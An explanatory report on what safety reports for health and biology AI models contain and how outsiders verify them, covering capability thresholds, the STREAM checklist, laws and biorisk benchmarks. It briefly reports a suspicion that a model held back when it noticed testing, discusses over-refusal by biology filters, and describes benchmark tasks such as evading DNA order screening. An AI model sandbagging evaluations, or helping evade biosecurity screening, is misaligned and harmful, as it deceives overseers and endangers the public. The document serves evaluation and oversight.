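# Safety reports for medical and biological AI releases: what they should contain and how to verify them

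## What a health or biology AI release is, and what its safety report is for

A deployment safety report is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe the dangers it tested for, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Developers usually call it a system card or a model card. OpenAI collects its cards on a web page called *Deployment safety*, where it says their purpose is to share how its models perform in evaluations, which risks it measures, and what it does to improve. Developers also publish these reports to meet legal requirements, such as California's.

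Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits its safety reporting between two documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single release. A separate risk report sets out the full argument about the dangers of all its models together, and the company does not renew it with every model. The card is mostly an update to that argument, covering what the new model changes. Cards also change after launch. OpenAI (2026) added a note and then an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card in late September, weeks after the model came out, so citations of a card need to include the version's date.

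### Four kinds of release

Most people who use AI for their health use a general assistant, a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, including a rash or a blood test. One current example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the model for slides and spreadsheets and also calls it the best in the world for scientists. That is the company's own assessment, but it shows that the product people ask about a headache is also sold as a research tool.

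A biology-specialised language model also works in text, but its developer tunes it for researchers and gives it only to users it has vetted. The main example is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company made that version by giving an existing model further training on life-science data and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, had no extra training and has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as the general assistant GPT-6 Astra, differing only in what it will answer and who may use it.

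Biological design models, unlike chatbots, output DNA or protein sequences or three-dimensional structures. One such model, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which proved viable in the laboratory. The paper also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely for that count, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The refusal training used for chatbots transfers poorly to biological design models, and developers have tried other measures, such as leaving the genomes of human viruses out of the training data.

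Software is broadly considered a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or monitor patients. A typical example is a program that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan. The maker then has to satisfy a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, about that use, and the most important evidence is in the regulatory file. General assistants are mostly not regulated this way because their makers do not present them as diagnostic tools, even if people use them for diagnosis.

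### Two families of harm

The first family is unintended harm to patients from wrong or missing advice. An assistant may give a wrong dose, or tell someone who needs emergency care to wait until Monday, which doctors call under-triage. It may also refuse to answer a harmless question, which is called over-refusal, and leave the person without advice.

Misuse is the risk that someone will deliberately use the model to make, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. This is hard for developers to address because the knowledge is dual-use: it serves legitimate research but could also serve an attacker. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, that what goes into a weapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford,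 told the same reporters that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on how large the danger is. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI gives uplift, meaning that people do better with it than with other resources such as the internet alone, but that so far it helps mainly with work done on a computer and much less at the laboratory bench.

One report should cover both misuse and harm to patients, because a safeguard against misuse can itself harm patients. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with broad biology filters that sent flagged questions to a different Claude model. The filters also caught ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind them and, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports, cut these biology "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular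 design still went to the other model. The 85% is the company's own figure, and people whose questions fell back still got an answer. But in a report confined to misuse, every one of those fallbacks would have counted as a success. The Fable 5.1 card covers both kinds of harm. It includes scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and evaluations on suicide and disordered eating, as well as the weapons tests.

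### Layers of safeguard, and the version that testers saw

A request about virus research, for example, may be subject to several layers of safeguards. Access rules come first and determine which version of the model the account can use. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, may then screen the request or the answer and block it; this is a system-level safeguard. The model may also decline because its developer trained it to, which is a model-level safeguard. Afterwards, the developer's monitoring may detect a suspicious pattern across many conversations and lead to a ban.

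Developers combine these safeguards differently. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, classifiers block most biology research tasks and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI used no automated real-time blocking and relied on vetting its customers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, runs a refusal test on which the best performers refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* attributes those scores to model-level and system-level safeguards working together. Testing a model without its system-level safeguards would miss part of that protection.

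So a test result applies to a configuration: the weights plus whatever safeguards, tools and computing budget the testers had switched on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights, but on one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and Rosalind refused 9.4%, Infobae reports. Smaller differences in setup also affect scores. OpenAI had to lower one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the testers had left web search on for Astra and off for the models they compared it with.

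A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Testers who want to measure underlying ability therefore ask for a version without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" and which customers never get. To measure what a member of the public could extract, testers need the released version with its filters running. Both results are useful, but one can't replace the other. For example, a high HealthBench score for the helpful-only model does not describe the answer a patient gets from the fallback model.

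Anthropic promises in the Fable 5.1 card to state which configuration it evaluated in each section, and mostly does, but the card is still hard to follow in places. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and Mythos goes to vetted users. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but in the methods section it writes that Mythos "has no safeguards" and describes the helpful-only version in almost the same words. Near the start of the chapter on catastrophic risk, it states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that the expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous help), the uplift trials and some automated tests used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The most likely explanation is loose drafting, but a reader who stopped at the first statement would misunderstand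 what Anthropic had tested.

### Capability thresholds

Under both companies' policies, the required strength of safeguards depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and ties to stronger protection. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. OpenAI later said it wanted a plan in place well before its models came near such abilities.

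Under the framework's April 2025 wording, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's concern about the High level, using the term "novice uplift", and quoted its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that the world had not yet reached the stage of wholly new biological threats. OpenAI first applied the High level to biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. It wrote at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that kind of help.

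OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, and Critical only in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this rating from the model's card, along with OpenAI's remark that it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses Critical in biology. He also notes that OpenAI found little change since GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, whereas Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. He suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, but he offers this only as the explanation that he thinks best fits the data.

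Anthropic's equivalents are CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. CB-1 and High describe much the same danger. CB-2 and Critical overlap less, because OpenAI's level also covers a model working alone, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model can replace a scarce specialist.

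Anthropic writes in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it writes more cautiously that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it conservatively treats the model as if it had. The summary therefore presents as a finding what the body presents as a precaution, though the safeguards are the same either way. Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2, and reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with that decision but objects to how Anthropic reached it, because the company has not made clear what higher result would have triggered the threshold. The objection is fair, because CB-2 is defined in words and somebody has to decide whether a set of scores meets that definition.

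### One claim, four questions

Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card that it has determined the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which is a typical safety claim. A reader can ask what the developer is claiming, what evidence supports the claim, which configuration it applies to, and who could check it.

Anthropic claims only that the model cannot yet replace a rare expert in developing a new weapon, and it holds that view "with some uncertainty". It does not call the model safe, and it accepts that the model may help someone with basic training to make a known weapon.

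The evidence for the claim is mixed. In its favour, biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, five teams that each paired biologists with specialists in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts on plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, both interpret this as showing that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, and that the experts kept only a modest edge because they were better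 at spotting fine technical details. This result fits the claim less well, though five teams are too few to settle it.

The configuration tested matters here. Anthropic's reasons for placing the model below CB-2 include poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The red-teamers saw such faults in the earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic concedes that the faults may be more pronounced in that variant than in the finished model. If so, part of the evidence for placing the model below CB-2 comes from a version with worse faults than the finished model.

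Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself. It published the scoring scale, so outsiders can see what a 2 means, but they can't check whether a given scenario deserved one. A vetted laboratory can apply for access to Mythos, but repeating the red-teaming requires the variant without safeguards, which an evaluator can get only with Anthropic's cooperation. Even then, the evaluator couldn't test the last step. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank Rand, told reporters for an Irish Times article that nobody can test biology from end to end, because nobody can run a study in which a person actually builds the weapon.

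## Reviews of published reports, and what standards and laws require in them

An outsider who can't repeat Anthropic's red-teaming can still check whether the card contains what a sceptical expert would need to know. Some researchers do this systematically by writing a checklist, marking each report against it, and publishing the marks. The method takes few resources and needs no help from the developer, and anyone who doubts a mark can check it against the report. The marks show only what the developer disclosed. If a report gives no margin of error, the developer may never have calculated one, or may have cut it to save space.

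### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist for this field, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. STREAM is short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its eight authors include staff of Stanford, SecureBio, the research institute GovAI, and METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. They consulted 23 experts, some at AI companies. SecureBio also builds tests whose results developers report, so it has a stake in how they are reported.

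They drew partly on medicine, where journals have long expected reports of clinical trials to follow a standard called CONSORT. As an example of what can happen when a company controls the evidence, they cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
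| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and in what format, how the answer key came about, and who or what did the grading |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
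| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have overturned it, the outlook for the next months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum and a full requirement. For example, a developer meets the minimum on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval, and the full requirement by also stating how many times it ran the test. Another criterion covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The minimum is to name those results, and the full requirement is to also say whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. A report scores 1 point for meeting the full requirement and 0.5 for meeting only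 the minimum. If it falls short of the minimum, it scores 0 on that criterion, even if it includes some of the extra detail.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They added the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. They count only what is in the report itself, so if a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper and the developer didn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit.

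STREAM was designed only for benchmarks, not for red-teaming or trials with people, though it offers some preliminary advice on trials. It therefore does not cover much of Anthropic's case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, including the expert ratings and the crop-disease exercise.

### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors used it to mark three company reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025): OpenAI's on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June version). They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the analysts marked the report separately and wrote down their reasons, and then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst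 did the first marking for Gemini. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

None of the reports came close to the pass mark. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report was ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for that test, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

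The companies left out different things. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's questions on solving problems in virus laboratories. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but no human results for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from across the three reports and found 16 of 23 criteria at least partly satisfied, including eight fully. (The total is 23 and not 28 apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders.) A company could therefore improve its report a good deal by copying what its competitors already publish.

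Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans. This showed that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues plotted published expert scores alongside Gemini's, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. They acknowledge that the virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

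No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example, a reader can't tell whether they test the recall of facts or the ability to plan. In November 2026, a year after the review, thezvi objected that Anthropic's CB-2 decision also lacked a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed it.

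There are reasons to read these marks generously. All three reports came out before STREAM, so no company could have followed it, and the reviewers had helped write the checklist. They acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some marks. The sample is also old. The reviewers called for new reviews as new models came out and had the impression that reports were growing more detailed, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM scoring of the 2026 reports.

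The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) supports that impression. It gives the output limit for each call to a model (65,536 tokens, or fragments of text) and states that the developer ran every automated benchmark three times. It explains that on three multiple-answer tests, a model got credit for a question only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect one. On three other tests, the developer recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, which addresses the problem of a refusal looking like ignorance. The developer used another AI model to identify the refusals, but that passage describes it only as "a frontier model", whereas under STREAM a report should identify the model that did the grading.

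### Broader and cheaper scorings

Other reviewers cover more companies in less depth. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compares what seven developers reported. For chemical and biological dangers, it credits Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus report with a "high level of detail" and more than ten evaluations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's with a moderate level of detail. It lists "None" for DeepSeek's R1. The praise for Anthropic is consistent with Reed and colleagues' marks, because a report can be better than its competitors' and still omit half of what an expert would want.

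Software can now do much of the work of scoring documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) evaluated the documentation of 50 models for less than three dollars in total. Its scoring scheme has 23 subsections and gives safety evaluation and critical risks a combined 45% of the weight. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Tests for hallucinations (facts that a model invents) were among the largest gaps, and they matter to anyone asking a model about a drug dose. The documents were also hard to compare. In a sample of them, the researchers found information on how to use a model under 97 different headings.

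Anthropic's 80% here and its best STREAM result, 11 out of 23, cover different models and different amounts of text, but most of the gap probably comes from the different questions the two schemes use. A general scheme can give a company credit for having a section on biological risk, while STREAM scores the section's contents. A transparency score is therefore hard to interpret without its checklist, and this will matter more as the collections grow. By June 2026, the database behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) held 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models, with English-language tests and the most advanced models overrepresented.

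### Public summaries of medical devices

The nearest equivalent of a system card for an AI medical device in the United States is the summary that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes after authorising the device. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of all 168 such devices authorised in 2024. It recorded how many summaries included each item, but did not combine the results into one score.

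Only 49 of the 168 summaries (29.2%) gave both sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Some of the others may have had good reason to omit them, since software that only sharpens a scan has neither. The missing details about the test patients are harder to excuse. Sex appeared in 43.5% of the summaries and race or ethnicity in 15.5%. Only 16.7% included a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, for how the manufacturer may later change the algorithm.

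Reviews need checking too. Almarie and colleagues write in their abstract that 15.5% of devices "provided demographic data", but in their results they give 15.5% as the figure for race or ethnicity alone, and 45.8% as the figure for either race or ethnicity or sex. A reader who relied on the abstract would think that only about a third as many summaries included demographic data as actually did.

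*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found even larger gaps in an earlier review. No demographic details of the patients studied were reported for 95.5% of devices, and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The paper adds that a summary may leave out information that the manufacturer gave the FDA, so a regulator can have read a detailed file even when the public summary is thin. A general assistant that answers health questions usually has no such file, so gaps in its public report are more serious.

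A longer report is not necessarily more useful. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that these summaries can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail and still give hospitals and patient groups few ways to judge a device. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Reports that came late or never

Reviewers also can't apply a checklist until a company publishes a report, and some companies have published late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge on safety reporting, which the company denied. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Reed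 and colleagues note that some other companies had released no report for their leading models, or one with too little on biology to assess.

These delays are easy to miss in later scorings. By December 2025, xAI was among the best performers in Mamirov and colleagues' ranking, and none of STREAM's 28 criteria concerns the date of publication. The date matters because during those six weeks, a hospital or a biosecurity researcher had to take xAI's safeguards on trust. When a model's weights are open, anyone can download and keep them, so a warning published after the release may come too late to act on.

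### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of "frontier" models to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card counts as the report if it has the required content.

Smaller companies need to report only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. It may cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed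 and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A company could comply with all of this and still fail most of STREAM's criteria, since a summary of results need not include the number of questions, the margin of error or an expert baseline. The law also leaves out much of health and biology. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Wrong doses given to thousands of patients in separate conversations would not qualify. The law also does not cover a biological design model like Evo 2, whose training used only a few per cent of the computing needed for a model to be covered.

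New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, its publication rules closely follow California's and apply to large developers. Both states also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

The European Union asks companies to disclose more, but mostly not to the public. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying duties in the EU's AI Act bind every provider of a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

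Under the safety chapter, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report before putting the model on the market. The company must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it ran and scored its evaluations and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These items closely resemble the ones that Reed and colleagues could not find in any public report. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

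### How much detail is safe to publish

Developers have a serious argument for withholding some information about dangerous-capability tests. A detailed account could show an attacker which steps the model helps with and how testers got past its safeguards. Even a vague account may draw attention to an idea that few people had considered.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by audience. It reflects early thinking among the forum's member AI companies. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the background of any participants, the main results and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses, training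 data and private test sets stay with those responsible for dealing with the risk. Developers can share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example question for each benchmark, with hazardous words such as the name of a virus removed. This answers much of the objection. The Forum made this recommendation on 18 March 2025, before any of the three reports that Reed and colleagues marked, but none of those reports included such an example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all members of the Forum. Companies may also worry that published questions will leak into later models' training data and spoil the test, but a single question does little damage.

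STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about how much detail on elicitation to publish. STREAM asks for prompts, tools and computing limits in detail, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. The Frontier Model Forum puts such detail in the restricted tier, since the same techniques could help someone misuse the model. It concedes that many experts wanted the detail made public and that it lacked the consensus to go further. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach, which would at least give readers a rough idea of how much effort the testers made.

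How much a company should reveal also depends on what it found. Some experts told the forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the evidence should contain little dangerous information. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may keep most of the detail private. By that reasoning, Anthropic should publish more evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 than about its CB-1 abilities.

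Readers then can't tell whether a report with little detail reflects a dangerous result or a careless developer. McCaslin and colleagues address this through attestation. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The tiers alone don't provide this check, because they specify who may see the information, not whether anyone has seen it. California's requirement to explain redactions is a weaker check, because the company that made the redactions also writes the explanation.

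### Complete and still wrong

A report with a perfect score can still have false conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer can meet their standard with badly flawed evaluations if it discloses enough for others to find the flaws. They warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A reviewer who reads only the document also cannot detect a result that the company invented or a test that it ran and never mentioned.

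An honest report can still mislead, as OpenAI's o3 report did on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virus laboratory. It disclosed that it had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and tested both models on it. Reed and colleagues recount that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% on the harder version. The easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models, and nobody could have learned that by reading the report more closely.

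## Benchmark tests of biological capability

OpenAI published o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence on whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Nobody can test that from start to finish, so developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with answers agreed in advance. A developer can give every new model the same benchmark and compare the scores, but someone still has to decide whether a score means a model has reached a capability threshold.

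### From a score to a threshold

A developer usually starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. The developer then identifies the steps where such a person would probably get stuck, writes or borrows questions about them, and sets a score above which it will treat the model as able to help. This threshold is often based on how human experts scored on the same test. Peppin and colleagues (2025) argue that a test needs a sound threat model to support a claim about biological risk. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of risk if the test covers a step that any competent student could manage.

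Low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed, even with good tools and plenty of computing, is unlikely to help a novice fix one, so a low score supports a claim that the model is below the threshold. A model that does well on the same questions removes one obstacle, but the novice may still fail at the others. A high score therefore means that the developer can no longer use that test to rule out the danger, but it doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold.

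Most of the older tests have reached that point. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which the research institute Epoch AI wrote after Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, found that models had mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and had since come close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception. Developers have since added tests aimed at the next level of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform the High threshold from those that inform Critical, and lists a few others as informational only.

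### Knowledge questions

Some questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include images. In the harder version, where a model must find every correct statement, a question with five statements has 31 possible answers, so guessing would score about 3%. The baseline for PhD-level experts is 21.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

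GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test, which SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts such as guessing the right option from its wording. The matching scores suggest that the model doesn't depend much on such shortcuts. It did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one about molecular biology and on World Class Bio, which covers highly specialised knowledge. Readers of a report that gave only the virology result would have inferred steady progress.

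OpenAI wrote its own multiple-choice test of biorisk knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. According to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, some answers should be known only to people who have tried a procedure themselves, and others would require tracking down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers.

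### Protocol troubleshooting

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can repair a laboratory procedure. To write each question, the research organisation FutureHouse inserted a serious error into a common published protocol. The question describes the failed result and asks for a fix. The original questions were multiple choice. OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't pick the most likely option from a list.

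Models are more likely to have read published protocols than unpublished ones. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with relevant doctorates to write out protocols they had used in the laboratory. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps. The test has three questions on each of 52 protocols, or 156 in total. A score of 60% on that many questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because questions about the same protocol are not fully independent.

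OpenAI uses a similar test, Labwork Bench, to measure the benefits of its biology models. The test measures whether a model can link a change in a real protocol to the result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% in June 2026, against 55.8% for the general model GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports this result in the card's chapter on beneficial capabilities, and ProtocolQA results in the chapter on dangers. Both tests involve working out what went wrong in a lab experiment, so someone assessing the risk should read both chapters.

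### Multi-step agent tasks

Developers increasingly release models as agents, which can run software, search the web and check their own work over many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models such tools and asked them to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, write code for a liquid-handling robot, and get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Each task corresponds to a step towards obtaining a dangerous sequence, but the three don't cover the whole path. Software marks the work against fixed criteria, which avoids disputes over grading.

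For the human baseline, between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task. They had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for finishing it and were not allowed to use AI. Their mean scores, out of 1, were 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on screening and 0.20 on the robot task. Experts with more time, or working in a team, might have done considerably better.

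Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the screening task every time, so those results don't measure their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on fragment design but refused more than half of the attempts. The researchers mark such results as low-confidence. The perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the robot task are more convincing because refusals were rare on that task.

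These were leading models in early 2026. In its later assessment, SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra without safeguards on a more advanced screening task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%. Another SecureBio test requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and in some cases its version outperformed the published one.

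### Three ways to count a refusal

Refusals affect scores on every kind of benchmark. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and refuses the other 20. Testers can score it in three ways:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong (raw score) | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Count them as correct | (60 + 20) ÷ 100 | 80% |

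The raw score is accurate only if the model would have got every refused question wrong. Leaving refusals out is accurate only if it would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, which is doubtful if it refuses the most specialised ones. Counting refusals as correct is accurate only if it knew the answer to every refused question. In this example, the model's underlying score is between 60% and 80%. If the threshold were 70%, whether the model crossed it would depend on the method.

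When scoring a benchmark, SecureBio excludes questions that a model refuses to answer, while OpenAI counts them as correct. Both methods produce a refusal-corrected score, but the scores can't be compared directly. OpenAI's method works for showing that a model is below a threshold, because the score already assumes that the model could have answered every refused question correctly. It is a poor way to measure progress, since a model can raise its score by refusing questions it would have got wrong.

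### GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on 30 October 2026, includes results from the company's biorisk knowledge test, and Infobae reported the main figures. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions. It scored 78.3% when refusals earned no credit and 85.0% when they counted as correct. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how refusals are scored.

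The method in the toy example would give a corrected score of 87.7% (78.3% plus 9.4%). The difference probably arises because OpenAI ran each question 32 times and based the 78.3% on the model's most frequent answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 20 times, answers it wrongly 4 times and refuses 8 times. The question counts as right because the correct answer was the most common. If OpenAI measured refusals across all attempts, the 8 refusals also add to the refusal rate, but treating them as correct wouldn't raise the score because the question already counts as right.

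OpenAI may instead have calculated the 85.0% from single attempts. If 75.6% of all attempts were correct, adding the 9.4% that were refusals gives 85.0%, and taking the most frequent answer to each question could have raised the score from 75.6% to 78.3%. Infobae reports the 9.4% as a share of questions but does not explain how OpenAI counted a question that the model refused in only some of its 32 attempts, so both explanations remain possible. Either way, a reader can't reproduce the corrected score from the two headline figures.

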